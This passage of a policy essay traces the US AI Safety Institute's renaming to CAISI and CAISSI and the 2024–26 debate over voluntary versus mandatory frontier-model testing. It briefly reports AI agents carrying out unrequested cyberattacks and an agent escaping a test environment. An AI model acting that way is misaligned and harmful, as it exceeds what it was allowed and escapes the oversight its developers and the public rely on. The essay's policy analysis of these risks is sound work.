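The institute's new name was apparently settled late. In May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported a planned name that kept the word "safety." On 3 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick instead announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In his *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that national security had long served as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and promised that "these standards" would no longer limit innovators.

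The institute never had the power to limit anyone, so that complaint doesn't describe it well. In the same statement, Lutnick also said CAISI would make sure commercial AI systems remained "secure to our national security standards." Carvao (2025), of Harvard's Kennedy School, called this language somewhat contradictory.

Most of CAISI's tasks had also been the institute's. It would develop voluntary standards, make voluntary agreements with developers, and test models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It would also be industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing, which is close to the partnership Kelly had described. Lutnick limited the tests to "demonstrable risks", which seems to address the complaint about theoretical dangers while keeping most of the institute's early programme.

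The larger changes were to the institute's international work. Kelly had wanted the international network to agree on common standards. Lutnick told CAISI to resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, help secure American dominance of international standards, and look for hidden flaws in adversaries' AI systems.

Observers disagreed about how much had changed. FedScoop, which covers federal technology, judged the main role "more or less the same." In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie welcomed the continuation of the institute's "core mission" on behalf of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had signed the July letter. A month later Carvao (2025) argued that the name marked a real shift, from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and global competition. The task list supports the view that the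 testing itself stayed much the same, but also Carvao's view that its purpose changed.

### What survived

The centre expanded its testing and on 5 May 2026 announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These added to earlier partnerships that it had renegotiated to fit the new administration's instructions. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with reduced or no safeguards so that testers could see what the models could do. Experts from other agencies contributed through a taskforce that Kelly's institute had set up in November 2024.

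Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the agreements a sharp change from the White House's earlier preference for rapid innovation without guardrails. They were more of an expansion for the centre, which had kept testing under its new name.

| | The institute under Kelly, 2024 | The centre, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary agreements and guidance | Voluntary agreements and guidance |
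| Developers with testing agreements | OpenAI, Anthropic | Earlier partnerships, plus Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI |
| Main risks tested | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons | The same, described as "demonstrable" |
| Aim abroad | Common standards among allies | American dominance of standards, less foreign regulation |
| Main public reason | Safety leads to trust, adoption and innovation | National security and competition with other countries |

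Neither Lutnick's statement nor the May announcement gives public trust as a reason for the tests. The work has so far continued without that part of Kelly's argument, probably because of another reason she gave. When Allen asked why companies could not do the job alone, she said that protecting national security is a core function of government, which an administration that rejected her view of regulation could still accept.

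The centre has been less secure than its list of agreements suggests. The government hired a director in April 2026 and dismissed that person within days, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. Collins (2026) reported in *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned* that the next director, Chris Fall, left in July after three months, without a public explanation. The head of NIST has since also served as acting director. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

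ABC News also reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Some thought that being closer to Trump might bring the centre more money and influence, but critics feared that officials might soften findings to suit the technology industry. Cruz, whose politics were very different from those critics', had raised much the same worry in 2024, when he objected to an institute run by White House officials and big technology companies.

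The lack of publication matters for Kelly's argument in particular because secret tests give a bank or a consumer no new reason to trust a model, even if the developer makes it safer by fixing faults that the government reports in private. The same problem affects the voluntary framework for testing frontier models that the White House completed in August 2026. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found that the administration had still not released it on 10 September. Buyers who haven't seen the framework can't ask whether a developer follows it.

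Trump announced in late September that the government would call AI "superintelligence", and the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists almost exactly the same tasks as Lutnick's statement, with "SI" in place of "AI". Asked at the time whether the industry needed guardrails, Trump said there should be "tremendous self-regulation", according to IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI 'superintelligence'* (2026).

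Trump softened his tone a little in November. Reuters reported that he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that the "bad elements" of AI needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation." He now accepted some safety measures but thought they could endanger the country's lead, whereas Kelly had argued that they would help to keep it.

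## The response from supporters of binding rules

Some of the institute's supporters wanted the kind of robust regulation that Trump opposes. The Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Policy and the youth-led campaign group Encode Justice favoured stronger rules than the institute could make. All three signed the July 2024 letter that quoted Kelly's argument and asked Congress to establish the institute in law.

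### Supporters who wanted more

The Center for AI Policy, a Washington group concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, had criticized the Senate bill three months before signing. In the group's *CAIP Statement on the Release of the Future of AI Innovation Act* (18 April 2024), its director, Jason Green-Lowe, welcomed the bill's plans for testing but objected that it "relies exclusively on voluntary standards." He expected some companies to cut corners to be first to market.

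The Center for AI Policy continued to support the AI Safety Institute. In *It's Time for Congress to Support the AI Safety Institute* (7 November 2024), the group complained that the institute's budget was small and that the Commerce Department could abolish the institute without asking Congress. Its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (19 March 2025) praised the voluntary guidance on misuse as "structured and pragmatic." That year the group also asked the Trump administration for mandatory national security audits. Supporting the institute is consistent with asking for mandatory audits, because a government that wants to make tests compulsory needs people who can run them.

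The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) studies the danger of losing control of advanced AI. In its *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), submitted on 9 September, MIRI commended the first draft of the US AI Safety Institute's guidance. But the draft dealt only with deliberate misuse, and MIRI wanted further guidance on accidents and on misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

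The Center for AI Safety, whose political arm also signed the July letter, had called for binding law in late May 2024. Its *AI Safety Newsletter #36* criticized the commitments that 16 companies had just made at the Seoul summit, arguing that companies could break their own safety policies without serious consequences. The issue linked to the institute's strategic vision but did not discuss the sentence about trust and adoption.

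These critics objected to voluntary standards in general, or to gaps in the institute's powers and guidance, rather than responding to Kelly's own statements. Their criticisms matter for her argument because she held that safety leads to trust, adoption and innovation, and the institute could pursue safety only by voluntary means.

### Testing by consent

*The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* (Haven, 2024), published on 20 September, examined the institute's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Stephanie Haven, a technology policy fellow at the University of California, Berkeley, had worked on election safety at Meta. She noted that the full agreements were not public. The announcement did not explain what would happen if a company ignored the test results, or which findings would call for action.

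Jackson (2024) explained in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the agreements were memorandums of understanding, which are not legally binding. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI and Anthropic agree to send models to US government*, the government could neither punish a company for withholding a model nor withdraw a model that failed.

Leading developers had already made a similar promise to the British institute in 2023. Haven found that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had kept it by June 2024. OpenAI had shared models after launch, but she could not establish whether it had shared any beforehand.

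This weakens the first step of Kelly's argument. A test makes a model safer only if the developer acts on the result, and buyers have less reason to trust the model if they know the developer can ignore that result. Haven wrote that enforceable standards had built trust in industries such as aviation. If she is right, safety can lead to trust much as Kelly said, but the law may need to require it.

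Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also wanted compulsory tests. "I think we absolutely have to make the testing mandatory," he said at the San Francisco meeting of safety institutes in November 2024, three months after Anthropic signed its agreement with Kelly's institute (quoted in the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Celebrates the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, 2024). He argued that otherwise nobody could verify that companies were following their own safety policies.

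The best reply is that access and technical skill had to come first, because Congress can hardly require a test that nobody knows how to run. Haven herself said the agreements let the institute build its ability to test models, so that it would be ready if testing later became routine or compulsory. She quoted Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who had called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea, but very difficult to implement."

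Lack of knowledge was still an obstacle in June 2026. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's commentary on a proposal for mandatory checks before release, points out that there were no agreed ways to evaluate several of the dangers, including loss of control. The drafters had left CAISI to develop the methods later, together with the companies it would be measuring, and had attached legal duties to "severe risk" without defining the term.

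A company that advertises voluntary safety practices and then drops them may also be liable for deceptive advertising, as a reader pointed out in a comment on the Center for AI Safety newsletter. The reader added that voluntary measures were the first step towards law in many industries.

Voluntary agreements can also take the place of law. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, welcomed his company's testing agreement with the institute and said it was important for such testing to happen at the national level. GZERO Media (2024) took this as a rebuke to California, which was considering binding rules of its own. The institute therefore appealed both to people who hoped it would lead to regulation and to those who hoped it would make regulation unnecessary.

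So far the second group has gotten more of what it wanted from Washington. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that expanded voluntary testing. Critics cited in Ars Technica's *Trump plan to test AI models has a problem* (2026) called the order's reassurances performative because it would change very little about how and when companies release models.

### The Humans First letter

A few weeks before Trump signed the order, more than 60 of his allies signed a letter asking him for much more. Humans First, a conservative group, organized the letter, which Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 18 May. The signers included Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, and Amy Kremer, a veteran Tea Party activist who chairs Humans First. About three dozen were church leaders, according to WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems*.

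The signatories wanted an executive order requiring testing and government approval of potentially dangerous frontier models before deployment. The approval requirement would let the government stop a release, which neither Kelly's institute nor its successor could do.

Like Kelly, the signatories quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* (2026) compared AI with aviation, but they did so to argue for binding rules. They pointed out that "aviation systems undergo rigorous certification" and wanted equal care for AI. They wrote that "we cannot trust these companies to police themselves." They shared Kelly's aim of having the United States lead the world in AI innovation, but rejected her reliance on companies' consent.

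The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* lists Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute among the letter's signatories. His organisation thus supported both Kelly's institute under Biden and a demand for compulsory approval under Trump. It also published a poll, reported in Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026), in which 79% of Republican voters favoured government testing before release. The poll's publisher campaigns for such rules, and voters who favour testing may not want officials to decide which models can be sold. Even so, the poll and the letter suggest that support for binding rules is not limited to the left.

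The White House was less receptive. Axios reported that even officials who supported testing had backed away from government approval. Daniel Schiff, a policy scientist at Purdue University, told WCBM it was unclear whether the letter alone would change anything. He thought the coalition behind it might have more effect because it had money and could work through churches, candidates and state politics.

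### Safety that does not pay

If safety is worth having because it leads to adoption, a safeguard that wins no customers seems to have no justification. This is a serious problem for safeguards against misuse, because most of the victims are not customers.

Green-Lowe's warning depends on the idea that a company will cut corners if being first earns it more than being careful, though nobody put the objection to Kelly's argument in those terms. The Center for AI Safety thought that profit motives could wear down safety practices even at companies with the best intentions.

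Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics at George Washington University, argued in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (September 2026) that regulation shapes market incentives, rewarding some uses of a technology and punishing others. On this view, whether safety is profitable depends partly on the law. Kelly's argument would then be more accurate in a country with strict rules, where careless companies lose money, than in one that relies on voluntary guidance.

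In Kelly's defence, she also gave national security and public safety as reasons for the institute's work when she spoke at CSIS, so her case for safety did not rest on adoption alone. NIST (2024) described the institute's purpose as both addressing the risks of advanced AI and speeding up safe innovation. Raimondo raised a concern that does not depend on whether safety increases sales when she opened the San Francisco meeting by warning of "the possibility of human extinction" and asking, "Why would we choose to allow AI to replace us?"

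This answers the charge that Kelly had no other reason for safety, but it leaves her with two reasons that favour different policies. If safety brings in customers, companies will want to be tested, and voluntary agreements may be enough. If the purpose is to protect the public, it is hard to see why testing should depend on the developer's consent. A supporter of binding rules can accept everything Kelly said about national security and use it to argue for powers she did not ask for.

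### When safety means delay

Kelly usually replied to questions about slowing down by saying that safety and innovation are not at odds. That reply does not help a developer decide how long to delay a launch when it finds a serious fault shortly beforehand.

Her argument can allow for delay if innovation is measured over a longer period. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model would earn its developer $10 million a month, and that a month's extra work would remove a 5% chance of an accident that stops sales for two years. The accident would cost $240 million, so the expected loss without the extra work is 0.05 × $240 million = $12 million. The delay is worthwhile because it costs less than that, at $10 million.

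If rivals launch during that month and take customers worth another $5 million, the delay costs $15 million, and the developer does better to take the risk. If all the rivals had to wait too, the cost would fall back to $10 million. Safety and innovation can therefore be compatible for an industry even when a single company loses by being careful.

Company leaders addressed this problem publicly in the autumn of 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published that September, Amodei (2026) called for slower improvement in AI capabilities so that work on preventing harm could keep up. His reasons were that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, which made progress much faster, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for.

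Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies and governments in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democracies then try to coordinate with authoritarian states. According to Karpf, Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably. Karpf asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all.

Amodei thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He also wrote that slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. If he is right, Kelly had less reason to discuss delay in 2024 than she would have now.

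His second essay, from November, turned the plan into an outline for legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still rejected a pause but wanted to "slow down enough to navigate it safely." He set out five principles, which Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarized as follows:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they begin to train a frontier model or use one internally.
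- Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models, with the power to block both releases and internal training.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies.
- Companies would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
- Companies could not train or deploy models beyond set levels of capability without matching gains in safety and security.

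The second principle would create the power that Kelly's institute lacked, and the head of the company where she now works is calling for that power.

Amodei treats safety and speed as a trade-off. He wrote that faster progress makes "the central tradeoffs more acute". Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic had put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei called "very substantial" when American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart. He thinks coordination can remove much of this disadvantage, because a developer loses less by waiting if its competitors wait too.

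Anthropic's own waiting period shows how much competition matters. Amodei suggested that the law start with a wait of 60 to 90 days, but his company adopted only 14. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters story, attributed the gap to pressure from investors to keep up with competitors. Yet Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, according to Parekh. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it gives no sign that investors thought the delay would do the company much harm.

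Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, thought the 14-day wait far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he assumed that after six more generations of models Anthropic could no longer stop AI, so six waits would gain only 84 days. He argued that a company on course to destroy the world should stop whether or not its rivals do. If the danger is as great as he believes, no amount of later innovation could justify the risk, and the calculation about lost sales is irrelevant.

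Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their proposal on 30 November, the same day as Amodei's second essay. They wanted developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each limit only after showing their safeguards are sufficient. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the plan a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

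In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman cited human empowerment as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit it. This resembles Kelly's argument, but they also accepted that caution can weaken a company's competitive position. OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a test environment, and they said this came "at a real competitive cost." They wanted shared rules so that careful companies would not fall behind.

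Such rules need a common measure, and OpenAI suggested perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text (lower is better). But Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that developers usually average the score over tokens, the pieces into which a model divides text, and that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's.

Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total logarithmic error of 700. A model that divides the passage into 1,000 tokens scores 0.70, and one that divides it into 1,250 scores 0.56. A limit at 0.68 would stop the second model and let the first continue. Averaging over characters instead of tokens would solve this problem, but the companies would still have to agree on which text to use and who runs the test.
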